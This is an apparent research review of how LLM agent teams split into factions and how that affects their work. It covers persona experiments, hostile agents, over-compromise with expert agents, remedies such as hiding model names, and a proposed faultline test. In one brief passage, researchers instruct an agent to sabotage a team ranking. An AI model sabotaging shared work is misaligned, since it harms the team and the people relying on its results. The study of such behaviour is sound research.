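Whether a split hurts the team's work depends on which differences the designer builds into the team and how the team combines opinions into a decision. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, tested teams of three to seven agents on common sense, multi-step reasoning, social situations and hidden hate speech. They used four small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and gave each agent in some teams a persona with a gender, age, ethnicity and occupation. In flat teams, agents discussed each question as equals and then voted. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions and made the final decision.

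Personas lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 percentage points in flat teams and 0.3 in hierarchical ones. But this compares agents with personas to agents without them, so the loss may come from playing a role at all. When Muralidharan and colleagues compared persona teams with each other, flat teams with more varied personas were slightly more accurate on the common-sense questions. Flat teams with personas were also better at spotting hate speech than flat teams without them.

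The team's structure mattered more. Flat teams outscored hierarchical ones by a reported average of 5.26 points, though the published scores for the individual models imply a gap of about 8. Adding a leader therefore reduced the persona penalty by about one point but lowered the overall score by at least five.

Mixing models can help if the team has a good way to choose among its members' answers. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) had three agents independently answer each of 42 tasks, such as debugging code or drafting a policy on facial recognition. They compared the team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the team did as well as Opus alone.

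| Team | How it reached one answer | Win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges picked the best | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked the best | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agents voted | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model blended the answers | 0.18 | 0.31 |
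| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Claude Haiku | Judges picked the best | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The last column is more reliable, because in the main results the same judges picked the winning answer and then graded it.

Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. If M is the average quality of the members' answers and O is the expected quality of the best one, the quality of the team's final answer is

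Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

where s is the skill of whoever chooses, from 0 for a random pick to 1 for a perfect one. A mixed team beats a uniform team of quality U when s is greater than

(U − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the uniform team scores 70, while the mixed team's answers average 62 and its best answer averages 76. The mixed team does better if s is above 8/14, or about 0.57. The researchers estimated the same threshold from a pilot study of eight tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.65. The formula assumes that quality rises linearly with s, so the exact number matters less than the principle that variety helps only if someone can recognize the best answer.

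These agents never talked to each other, so they could not split. The result shows what a mixed team can contribute before any discussion, and how much of that a poor decision procedure can waste.

### Does hostility between agents hurt the work?

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) made agents hostile by telling them, for instance, that they were very unkind, selfish and distrustful. Control agents had a blunt but neutral persona, described as candid and skeptical of consensus. Teams of three wrote computer games, and teams of five developed research ideas. A judge model counted how many milestones each team reached.

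| Model | Coding: ordinary | Coding: hostile | Coding: blunt | Research: ordinary | Research: hostile | Research: blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

Hostility severely damaged the research done with three of the four models. For GPT-4o, most of the damage came from the insulting adjectives, since the blunt persona did far less harm. For Grok-3 and DeepSeek, the blunt persona did almost as much harm as the hostile one.

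Keluskar and colleagues conclude that coding is largely protected from hostility between agents, because a program has to follow the same formal rules however the agents treat each other. This is plausible, but three of the four models reached 14–27% fewer coding milestones when hostile. Only the drop for Grok-3 was statistically significant, but with just five coding tasks the study could easily have missed a real effect.

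The same personas had an even larger effect on bargaining between a buyer and a seller. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 37% to 1% for GPT-4o, and from 31% to 0% for Claude. The GPT-4o agents still moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for ordinary agents, but they almost never accepted an offer. A team with two stubborn subgroups could get stuck in the same way, making many proposals without reaching a decision.

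Every agent in these hostile teams had the same persona, so the results show how much conflict hurts a team without a faultline. A pilot experiment also placed one hostile agent in an otherwise ordinary team, in 18 combinations of three models, both kinds of teamwork and three positions in the speaking order. Keluskar and colleagues recommend using such an agent as a critic that speaks first, and speaking first was the least harmful position in four of the six pairings of model and kind of teamwork. However, all 18 teams scored below the ordinary team, and five scored below even the team in which every agent was hostile. Useful disagreement probably requires an agent that objects for good reasons.

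### When agents compromise too much

A team's work can suffer just as much when its members are too accommodating. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents exercises that psychologists had designed for people. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The error was the total distance between the items' positions in the team's ranking and in NASA's.

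The team's error was 82% higher than the expert's, even though the other agents knew who the expert was and were urged in their prompts to defer to it. The gap was 59% in a similar exercise about a shipwreck and 74% in one about choosing a student president. These agents ran on two older, cheap models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

Teams of stronger models also scored 8.1% to 37.6% below the ceiling on five question-answering benchmarks, where the ceiling counts a question as solved if at least one member knows the answer. These teams did not know who was best on each question. When the researchers told them, the gap shrank by a third to just over a half. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest benchmark, accuracy rose from 29% to 35%, with a ceiling of 46.5%. Failing to find the expert therefore explains part of the loss on the benchmarks, but not the loss in the Moon and shipwreck exercises,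 where naming the expert made no clear difference.

The transcripts suggest why the teams ignored their experts. In one, two agents wanted to move a heating unit up the list. The expert explained that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and that their suits controlled the temperature. A teammate called these valid points but proposed ranking the unit eighth as a compromise. Across 30 transcripts per exercise, teams that made more proposals like this tended to have larger losses, with correlations of 0.55 for the Moon exercise and 0.69 for the student president exercise. Teams that deferred more to the expert tended to have smaller losses. Larger teams also did worse relative to their expert.

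Pappu and colleagues found one benefit of compromise. When they told an agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's results barely suffered, probably because the other agents diluted its advice as they had diluted the expert's.

None of this involves a faultline. A team with perfectly cross-cutting values could still lose its best idea by averaging its members' views. The risk is especially high for rankings, budgets and deadlines because they allow a middle position. A team that must either release a product or hold it back can't compromise as easily. A subgroup might help in such a case if it gave the expert an ally, but Pappu and colleagues did not test this.

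### Forming teams with weak faultlines

The most direct remedy is to put agents together in a way that avoids a strong faultline. Bahargam and colleagues wrote an algorithm, FaultlineSplitter, that sorts a large pool of people into equal-sized teams with as few conflict triangles (two members alike, the third different) as possible. They proved that finding the best solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large pool. FaultlineSplitter instead improves a random starting point:

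1. Divide the pool into teams at random.
2. For each person and each team, count the conflict triangles the team would have with that person in it. Adjust the count for team size, since a team that gains a member has room for more triangles.
3. Rank all these pairings from the lowest count to the highest. Go down the list, assigning each person to the first team that still has room.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total number of conflict triangles stops falling.

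In tests on census records and data about computer scientists, the algorithm produced fewer conflict triangles than two simpler methods, one that built teams one at a time and one based on clustering. Its advantage shrank as the teams got larger. It could sort 1,600 people into teams of five in less than two minutes. Nobody worked in these teams, so the tests don't show whether the algorithm's teams perform better.

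Minimizing this score can backfire for agents. Suppose a designer has eight agents, one for each combination of high (1) and low (0) priority on caution, honesty and privacy, and wants two teams of four. The table compares two ways to divide them.

| | Mixed on every value | Sorted by caution |
|---|---|---|
| First team | 111, 100, 010, 001 | 111, 110, 101, 100 |
| Second team | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 011, 010, 001, 000 |
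| Conflict triangle score per team | 4 | 2.67 |
| Fau | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| ASW | 0 | 0.17 |

Sorting by a single value gives the lowest possible conflict triangle score, so a perfect version of the algorithm would sort teams this way. But the resulting teams have stronger faultlines by both Fau and ASW. One team is also entirely cautious and the other entirely bold, so the bold team has nobody to object to a risky release.

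A diverse team can still score zero if all its members differ from each other, but that requires at least as many categories as members. This is realistic for nationality but impossible for four agents that each rate a value as either high or low.

When the team is small, a designer can calculate ASW for every possible combination of agents instead of using the algorithm. Choosing four agents from a pool of 20, for example, gives 4,845 possible teams. It would be sensible to set a minimum level of diversity on each value that matters for the task, then pick the team with the weakest faultline from those that meet the minimums. It is also important to leave out irrelevant values. Bahargam and colleagues warn that trying to avoid faultlines on every attribute can rule out good teams because of divisions that don't affect the work.

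### Hiding identities

If agents split along visible labels, removing the labels is an easy and effective remedy. In the games run by Del Giudice and colleagues, this eliminated both the factions and the extra costs. But it can't hide a difference in values, because agents still read each other's arguments.

Hiding who wrote each answer addresses a different problem, which is that agents can favor an answer because of who wrote it. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied debates among five agents running on the same model. In each round, an agent saw its own previous answer and one teammate's, labeled by author. When the two answers differed on medical exam questions, agents running on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the teammate's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. When the researchers removed the labels and listed the two answers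 in random order, the rates became 51% and 49%, about what two copies of the same model should produce if neither has better information.

This change also made the agents 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a teammate's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a teammate's right one. Even so, the teams' final answers were about as accurate on the benchmarks as before. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected because hiding who wrote each answer removes a bias but adds no information about which answer is right.

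Hiding family names can increase agreement because it gives agents one less reason to divide. Hiding authorship can have the opposite effect, since agents then have one less reason to copy each other and the team may keep more of its disagreement. A designer worried about bland agreement would want to hide authorship.

The main drawback of either is that agents can no longer tell who deserves more trust. In benchmark tests by Pappu and colleagues, naming the most expert agent raised the team's accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Choi and colleagues tested for this drawback by giving one agent a doctor persona. Hiding authorship made teammates a third less likely to adopt the doctor's answer, but it had the same effect on a general assistant's answer. The two agents were about equally accurate, so the doctor had no real extra expertise for the team to lose.

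Del Giudice and colleagues suggest showing agents only the teammates' skills that matter for the task. The software that coordinates the team would keep the model names, so developers could still trace a problem to a model. But a skill description is also a visible label, and in their experiments even colors were enough to divide a team. Developers would need to check that a description like "database specialist" doesn't divide a team the way a model name like "Qwen" does.

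### Overlapping values and a shared goal

Designers can also leave the differences in place and give agents something in common. Overlapping values made clusters less isolated in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*. But that study didn't measure work quality, so it is unclear whether this would help a team finish a task.

Overlap also narrows the range of views. If every agent that values security also values conformity, no agent will defend security while questioning the rules. Agents that share values with both sides may be the most likely to suggest a middle position, which helps if the team is deadlocked but could hurt if one side is right.

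Stressing a shared goal is easy, and in human management teams faultlines seemed harmless when members felt they shared objectives. The agents in the experiments by Del Giudice and colleagues also shared an objective, yet they still split when they could see labels. Writing a shared goal into the prompt is therefore not enough to prevent a split. It may still help, but the experiments didn't test this because they never removed the goal for comparison.

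A goal can also be too vague to settle a disagreement. Agents that all want to "build a good product" can still disagree about whether to ship on Friday with a minor defect. A specific rule about the trade-off, such as "delay the release if any user could lose data", would prevent more arguments, but the designer would then have decided the question in advance, and the team's different values would no longer contribute to the decision.

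Telling agents to be nicer is unlikely to help much. Keluskar and colleagues also tested very kind and cooperative personas and found no significant effect on coding or research. They argue that training has already made these models about as agreeable as they can be. The kind personas raised GPT-4o's share of successful negotiations from 37% to 71%, but agents that accept offers more readily may also accept worse ones.

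### Comparing the remedies

Another option is to let the disagreement stand and change who makes the final decision. In the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues, separate judges produced a much better result from the same three answers than a vote or a blend did. A judge prevents deadlock and protects minority opinions, because a good proposal has to convince only the judge. However, if the dispute is about values, there is no correct answer to find, so the judge will apply its own priorities, and one model's values will in effect replace the team's.

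| Remedy | What it could reduce | Evidence from agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming teams with weak faultlines | Conflict and slow decisions | No test of performance | Can remove useful disagreement |
| Hiding model names | Splits by label and the delays they cause | Controlled experiments in two games and a science quiz | Hides real differences in ability |
| Hiding who wrote an answer | Copying teammates | Controlled experiments on four benchmarks, with little change in accuracy | Makes it harder to defer to an expert |
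| Overlapping values | Isolated clusters | A comparison of conversation networks | Narrows the range of views |
| A shared goal | Conflict | Agents with a shared goal still split by label | A precise goal settles questions the team could have debated |
| A separate judge | Deadlock and bland compromise | A controlled experiment with agents that did not talk | The judge's values decide |

Hiding model names is the best first step, because it is easy, reversible and well supported. If the team still can't agree, adding a separate judge is a better next step than making the agents more alike, at least when the judge can tell better answers from worse ones. Changing the team's composition makes most sense when the same agents will face many decisions about the same values, because a split can then recur and do damage over time. Even then, the designer should compare the new team's results with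 the old team's, because fewer arguments may only mean that the agents have stopped raising objections.

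## Has a faultline score been tested on agent teams, and what would a fair test be?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a faultline score on a team of language model agents. To run such a test, researchers would calculate Fau, ASW or a similar score from the agents' attributes and check whether teams with higher scores split more. Researchers have done these two steps separately. Bahargam and colleagues, for example, scored invented teams and teams of students, and other researchers have varied the mix of agents in a team and recorded how the agents behaved.

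### The closest studies of agents

Del Giudice and colleagues come closest, because their method detects subgroups from votes and messages alone. They did not calculate a faultline score, but their data allow a rough check of the idea behind one. Each agent's label matched its actual model when agents saw true family names, but not when the researchers shuffled the names. Faultline theory predicts stronger factions when these two attributes line up. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the communities followed the visible labels more closely with true names than with shuffled ones (one was a tie, and one went the other way), but the average difference in AMI was only 0.09 in the leader election and 0.02 in the exclusion game. The difference may also have nothing to do with the attributes lining up, since some agents may find a false name less convincing than a true one.

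Other studies change a team's composition without changing how its attributes line up. Bin Tareaf notes that earlier studies of agent societies did not compare compositions, but the simulations that filled this gap changed only the level and spread of each personality trait. Muralidharan and colleagues compared teams with more and less varied personas. Keluskar and colleagues mostly used teams whose members all had the same personality, which rules out a faultline.

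*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) examines average dissimilarity, the main rival to a faultline score. Each group had ten personas drawn at random from a library of 20, and the analysis tested whether groups with less similar personas had different outcomes. Having personas at all seemed to matter more than which ones a group had. But random draws are a weak test of composition, because two groups of ten from the same 20 personas share five on average, and the standard deviation of the diversity score was only 7% of its mean. A study of faultlines should construct teams that differ sharply in composition rather than draw them at random.

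### People who saw a split between humans and AI

The best-known faultline result involving AI agents is about the people who worked with them. The University of Arizona's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Team?* describes a study in which Agrim Sachdeva had teams create a retail advertisement by combining text, an image and a slide design. The teams ranged from all-human groups to one person with three AI agents. People were more likely to see a split between humans and AI agents when the team had equal numbers of each. When AI agents outnumbered people, people identified less with the team and were less satisfied, although the finished work was about as good. A single visible AI agent in a mostly human team did not cause the same problem.

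The university has published no sample size or effect sizes, so readers cannot tell how strong these effects were. The pattern fits ASW better than Fau. If being human or AI is the only attribute, Fau is 1 for every mixed team. In a team of four, ASW is 1 for two people and two agents but 0.75 for three of one kind and one of the other. This explanation is after the fact, though. The study examined how people perceived their teams. It did not test whether the AI agents saw a split or acted on one, and it did not measure anyone's values.

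An older experiment shows that the same mix can divide in a different place. *Subgroup Formation in Human-Robot Teams* (You and Robert) reports on 44 teams of two people and two robots, in which each person worked with one robot. Subgroups formed when people identified with their robots and were less likely to form when people identified with the whole team. The division apparently ran between the two person-robot pairs, not between the people and the robots. A score based only on who is human would have misplaced the division because it leaves out who worked with whom.

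### A proposed test with eight agents

This proposed test, which nobody has run, compares two teams of eight agents. Each value is a high priority for the same number of agents in both teams, but individual agents combine the values differently. In the table, 1 means high priority and 0 means low priority, in the order caution, honesty and privacy.

| Agent | Aligned team | Cross-cutting team | Model family | Label |
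|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | Qwen | teal |
| B | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | Gemma | teal |
| C | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | Gemma | maroon |
| D | 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 | Qwen | maroon |
| E | 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 | Gemma | maroon |
| F | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | Qwen | maroon |
| G | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 | Qwen | teal |
| H | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | Gemma | teal |

Each value splits each team four against four. In the aligned team, all three values make the same split, so Fau is 1. In the cross-cutting team, each agent has a different combination, and Fau is 1/3, as in Team 2 of the four-agent example. The ASW scores are 1 and 0.18, respectively.

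In both teams, each model family and each label has two agents on each side of every value, and each family has two agents with each label. The groups that form will therefore show whether the agents are following values, model family or labels. In the aligned team, the split follows values if A, B, C and D side together, model family if A, D, F and G do, and labels if A, B, G and H do.

It would be better to give each agent three persona sentences of similar length than to leave a value out of some personas, because those personas would be shorter and the difference in length could affect behavior. Each sentence would rank one pair of values: caution and speed, honesty and tact, or privacy and convenience. The rankings would differ between agents. Researchers would then measure each agent's values twice before the team's first message and calculate the faultline scores from these profiles.

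Half the teams would start with a task that involves the values. They might have to decide whether to release a product with a minor defect, tell a customer about a harmless mistake, or keep users' data to make logging in easier, with several decisions for each value. The other half would make the same number of decisions that don't involve any of the values, such as choosing between equally good file layouts. For each task, half the teams would see the color labels and half would see only agent numbers. Two compositions, two tasks and two label settings make eight conditions. With 50 runs per condition, the number Del Giudice and colleagues used, the test would need 400 runs.

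### What to count as a split

A fair test can't use votes on the value questions as its main outcome. If agents vote as their personas suggest, the aligned team will split the same way every time and the cross-cutting team won't, even if the agents never communicate. That would confirm that the personas work, but a faultline score is supposed to predict something about how the team interacts.

A better outcome to measure is whether the division spreads to matters unrelated to the values. After the first task, every team would vote on several neutral questions, such as which of two project names to use or which agent should write the final report. Agents with the same values have no reason to prefer the same name, so a split along the value line would suggest that they were following their allies. A control group with the same prompts and questions but no messages between agents would show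 how much of the agreement exists without contact.

Messages provide a second outcome if each agent has to choose two teammates to write to in each round. In both teams, an agent has three teammates on its own side of any value and four on the other. Agents that choose at random would therefore send 4/7 of their messages, or 57%, across the line. A common index of segregation is

E-I = (external links − internal links) ÷ (external links + internal links)

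It runs from −1, when all links stay within subgroups, to 1, when all links cross between them. Agents that choose at random would score 0.14 here, so a score of 0 would already indicate a slight preference for one's own subgroup.

The aligned team has one predicted line, but the cross-cutting team has three equally good ones. Researchers who look for the strongest split along any of the three have three chances to find a strong one by luck. For each team, they should repeat the calculation with the agents' profiles shuffled and subtract the average shuffled result from the real one, to make the two teams comparable.

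The design also allows a more precise comparison using agents A and H, who have opposite values. Each keeps the same profile, family and label in both teams. If only the similarity between two agents matters, A and H should treat each other the same way in each team. If lined-up attributes matter, they should write to each other less and agree less often on neutral questions in the aligned team, where each has three identical allies. A pair such as B and G can't be compared this way because their values differ between the two teams.

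### Which results would count for and against the score

A faultline score is useful only if it predicts splits better than simpler measures do. The table shows what each one predicts.

| Predictor | Aligned team | Cross-cutting team | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fau | 1 | 0.33 | The aligned team splits more, by value |
| ASW | 1 | 0.18 | The aligned team splits more, by value |
| Average value distance (share of the maximum) | 0.57 | 0.74 | The cross-cutting team splits more |
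| Model family | 4 against 4 | 4 against 4 | Both split by family |
| Visible label | 4 against 4 | 4 against 4 | Both split by label, but only when they can see labels |

Average distance is higher in the cross-cutting team because no two of its agents are identical, while 12 of the aligned team's 28 pairs are. The two kinds of score therefore predict opposite results, so a clear result in either direction would favor one of them.

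The best result for a faultline score would be that, with the labels hidden, the aligned team splits more along the line between D and E, both in neutral votes and in messages. The split should also be larger after the task that engages the values than after the file-layout task. If it is equally large after both, agents may be reacting to something else about the personas, such as their tone.

Several results would count against the score. The two teams might split equally often, or the cross-cutting team might split more. The groups might form by family or label rather than by values. The aligned team might divide on the value questions but cooperate normally on everything else, behaving no differently from agents that never exchanged messages.

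There is also a serious risk that no team will split. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) reports that, in all five models tested, agents with strong opinions either moved towards a hostile neighbor or did not react. In networks of two communities with opposed opinions, the gap between the communities shrank to roughly 38–55% of its original size with ordinary agents, but hardly changed when the agents had a confirmation bias. The researchers had to induce polarization, because it did not arise by itself.

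If no team splits, the result would be hard to interpret unless the same models split in another setting. Researchers could first run the exclusion game with visible labels, which reliably divided the open-weight models that Del Giudice and colleagues tested. If a model forms factions in that game but the aligned team stays united, the result is evidence against the value score. If the model never forms factions, the test provides little evidence about the score, although that would be good news for anyone building teams with it.

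A test with fifty runs per condition would detect a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations four times out of five. Each run should count as a single observation, because eight agents that have read one another's messages are not independent. Even a clear difference between these two teams would show only that the extremes differ. When three values each split eight agents four against four, Fau can only be 0.33, 0.42, 0.50, 0.60, 0.67, 0.75 or 1. A follow-up study could build teams at each of these seven levels and check whether splits become more common as the score rises.

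The researchers would also have to fix the weights in advance, because the scores depend so much on them, as Bahmani and colleagues found. For example, tripling the weight of caution leaves the aligned team's Fau at 1 but raises the cross-cutting team's from 0.33 to 0.82 (9/11).

### High scores by chance

Small teams often get high faultline scores by chance. Meyer's mixed team of six has no obvious subgroups, but its Fau is 0.55. A permutation test shows how unusual a score is:

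1. Calculate the team's score.
2. Shuffle the scores on each value among the agents, separately for each value. This keeps the amount of diversity the same but breaks up any alignment.
3. Calculate the score of the shuffled team.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled teams that score at least as high as the real one.

We can work out the result exactly for a team of four agents, which can be divided into pairs in three ways. If each of three values splits the team two against two, the second value has a one in three chance of making the same split as the first, and so does the third. All three line up in one-ninth of shuffles, for a Fau of 1. Exactly two line up in two-thirds of shuffles, for a Fau of 2/3, and none do in the remaining two-ninths, for a Fau of 1/3. The average Fau is 0.63. A team of four with three such values can never have a statistically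 significant faultline, because even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.11.

A team of eight agents allows a much better test. There are 35 ways to divide it into two groups of four, so all three values split the team the same way in only one shuffle out of 1,225. The average Fau of a shuffled team is 0.48, and about 4% of shuffles reach 0.75 or more. A Fau of 0.5 is therefore ordinary, although it is well above the minimum.

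Measuring many values makes it easier to find a faultline that isn't there. With ten unrelated values that each split eight agents evenly, there is a 76% chance that at least two line up perfectly, and an 8% chance that at least three do. A score for the full profile is less misleading, since the unrelated values mostly cancel out. But a researcher could see a team split, look for values that match, and calculate the score from those alone. A fair comparison would then require repeating the same search on the shuffled teams.

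When values naturally go together, as neighbors on Schwartz's circle do, shuffling each value separately creates teams with combinations that real agents rarely have, so almost any real team looks unusually aligned by comparison. Drawing whole agents at random from a large pool avoids this problem. It shows whether a team is more divided than a typical team from that pool, which is the more useful comparison for a designer.

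The match between predicted and actual groups also needs a chance baseline. If the eight agents split four against four at random, they match the predicted groups exactly in one case out of 35, but at least six of the eight are on their predicted sides in 17 cases out of 35, or 49%. Getting six out of eight right in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the prediction works, which is another reason to repeat each condition many times.

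### Measuring values and conflict from the same text

A profile taken from a team's own discussion can describe a split but not predict it. In the extreme case, eight agents vote at random on three questions, and the researcher uses those votes both as the agents' profiles and as the outcome. The profiles would correlate perfectly with the outcome, but only because both are the same data.

Measuring the profiles before the discussion prevents the most obvious version of this problem, but a milder one can remain. If researchers measure an agent's caution with a dilemma about delaying a release, and the team's task is also about delaying a release, a correct prediction shows only that the agent answers the same question consistently. The dilemmas should be about other subjects, such as medical treatment or building safety. Any judge that codes the team's messages should not know the agents'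 profiles or which team they belong to. Researchers can count the neutral votes without a judge, which also helps.

### Personas that act out a conflict

A persona can already include the conflict that researchers are using it to explain. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built up to 500 agents from answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey and placed them on a simulated social network. Each persona included statements such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of people and groups that the agent loved or hated. Agents read posts, shared some and decided whether to follow the accounts that posted them.

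The agents were polarized before they had any contact. When they rated each party from 0 to 100, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than among the people the personas were based on. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats the same way. Once on the network, agents with full personas formed almost no links across party lines.

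Michailidis and colleagues then removed parts of the personas without changing the platform. Removing the love and hate lists brought the agents' ratings down to the human level but did not change whom they followed. When they also removed the statement of party identity, the network moved from near-complete segregation towards integration, even though the agents kept their ideology and their views on the country's problems. Most of the result therefore depended on a few sentences about belonging to a side.

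In the proposed test, the personas should mention only priorities. "You put caution before speed" is fine, but "you are one of the cautious ones" or "you can't stand people who rush" would tell the agent to form a group or dislike its opponents. Before the team meets, researchers could also ask each agent separately whether it would rather work with a cautious or a fast colleague. If agents already refuse to work with the other side, a later split isn't evidence that the team's composition caused it.

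Adding harmless details does not solve this problem. Michailidis and colleagues told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. This did not reduce political polarization, and as the political statements disappeared, agents began to sort themselves somewhat by their feelings about soccer. Any sentence in a short persona may lead agents to take sides, so researchers should check whether extra details happen to align with the values.

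Removing the partisan statements from agents' public biographies alone hardly altered the network, while changing their personas had a much larger effect. This need not contradict the experiments with visible model names, because the agents on the social network still revealed their politics through the posts they shared. The agents in the games had no personas, so a name was one of the few differences they could act on.

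### Values that drift during the task

An agent's values can change between the measurement and the vote. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents that had to argue for a perspective drifted towards the model's own biases. If all eight agents drift towards caution, for example, the aligned team may stop disagreeing about it before the neutral votes begin. The score would then fail as a prediction even though it described the team correctly at the start.

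Researchers can track this by measuring the profiles again after each stage. Surveying the working agents directly might remind them of their differences, and repeated surveys alone can make some models more extreme. It would be safer to copy each agent along with everything it has read, survey the copy and then discard it, so that the working agents never see the survey.

The later profiles help to explain a result, but the prediction should still use the original ones. The later profiles should also include faultline distance, because Fau stays at 1 even if every agent in the aligned team moves halfway towards the team's average. When a team converges, its final position can help to show why. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* distinguishes groups that average their members' views from groups in which the model's prior opinion overrides them. A team that starts evenly divided and ends with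 everyone in favor of caution has probably followed the model's preference, since averaging would have left it in the middle.

The vote's format may also affect how much disagreement is left to measure. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites another study in which agents allocating funds tended towards consensus, but kept more diversity when they formed opinions freely than when they chose among fixed options. A test that uses only two-way votes could therefore underestimate how divided the agents still are.

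### Small changes to the prompt

The result may depend on details unrelated to values. A small change in how agents read a prompt can grow as they react to one another, which Ye and colleagues call a butterfly effect. They demonstrated it in two case studies, with 30 runs per condition.

The first was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game in which the layout of a persona changed how often agents cooperated. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00 points more per round with their persona in a table than with it in prose. That is the largest possible gap, because defecting against this opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. The agents must therefore have defected in virtually every round with the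 table and cooperated in virtually every round with the prose.

When two agents with the same layout played each other, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by about 77 percentage points depending on the layout, which was similar to GPT-5.2. The difference was about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms also increased cooperation. Changing how the agents saw the game's history made little difference, so some details need less scrutiny than others.

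The second case study put 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation into a social network for 15 rounds. The table shows how the setup affected the share of interactions between agents on the same side.

| Change | Share of interactions on the same side |
|---|---|
| More links between like-minded agents at the start (three levels) | 46% → 54% → 54% |
| Recommended posts per agent raised from 5 to 10 | 54% → 57% |
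| Different agents in the best-connected positions | between 69% and 76% |
| How often agents were active, or how much they remembered | no significant change |

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the social situation from changes that should be irrelevant, like the layout of a persona. A network that starts with more links between like-minded agents is a different social situation, so a different outcome is reasonable. If the outcome changes with the layout, the finding depends on the implementation and may not be about social behavior.

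In a faultline test, the persona layout has to be the same for all eight agents. If the cautious agents had prose personas and the others had tables, the layout alone could divide the team. Researchers should repeat the main comparison with several layouts, different wording for the values, and a different order of speakers. They should do this on more than one model, because a test on DeepSeek-V3.2 alone would have missed the effect of layout completely.

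Team size needs the same treatment. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found that interaction can strengthen individual models' biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences. These effects do not change steadily with the number of agents, so a result from eight agents may not hold for four or thirty.

Researchers should decide before the first run which variations to test and what would count as the same result. For example, they could require the aligned team to split more than the cross-cutting team in every layout and on every model. Ye and colleagues propose four verdicts for such a check: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. If the difference appeared in every layout but only on open-weight models, the finding would be limited in scope, and a designer could still use the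 score for teams that run on those models. If it appeared only when the personas were written as bullet lists, the score would have failed.
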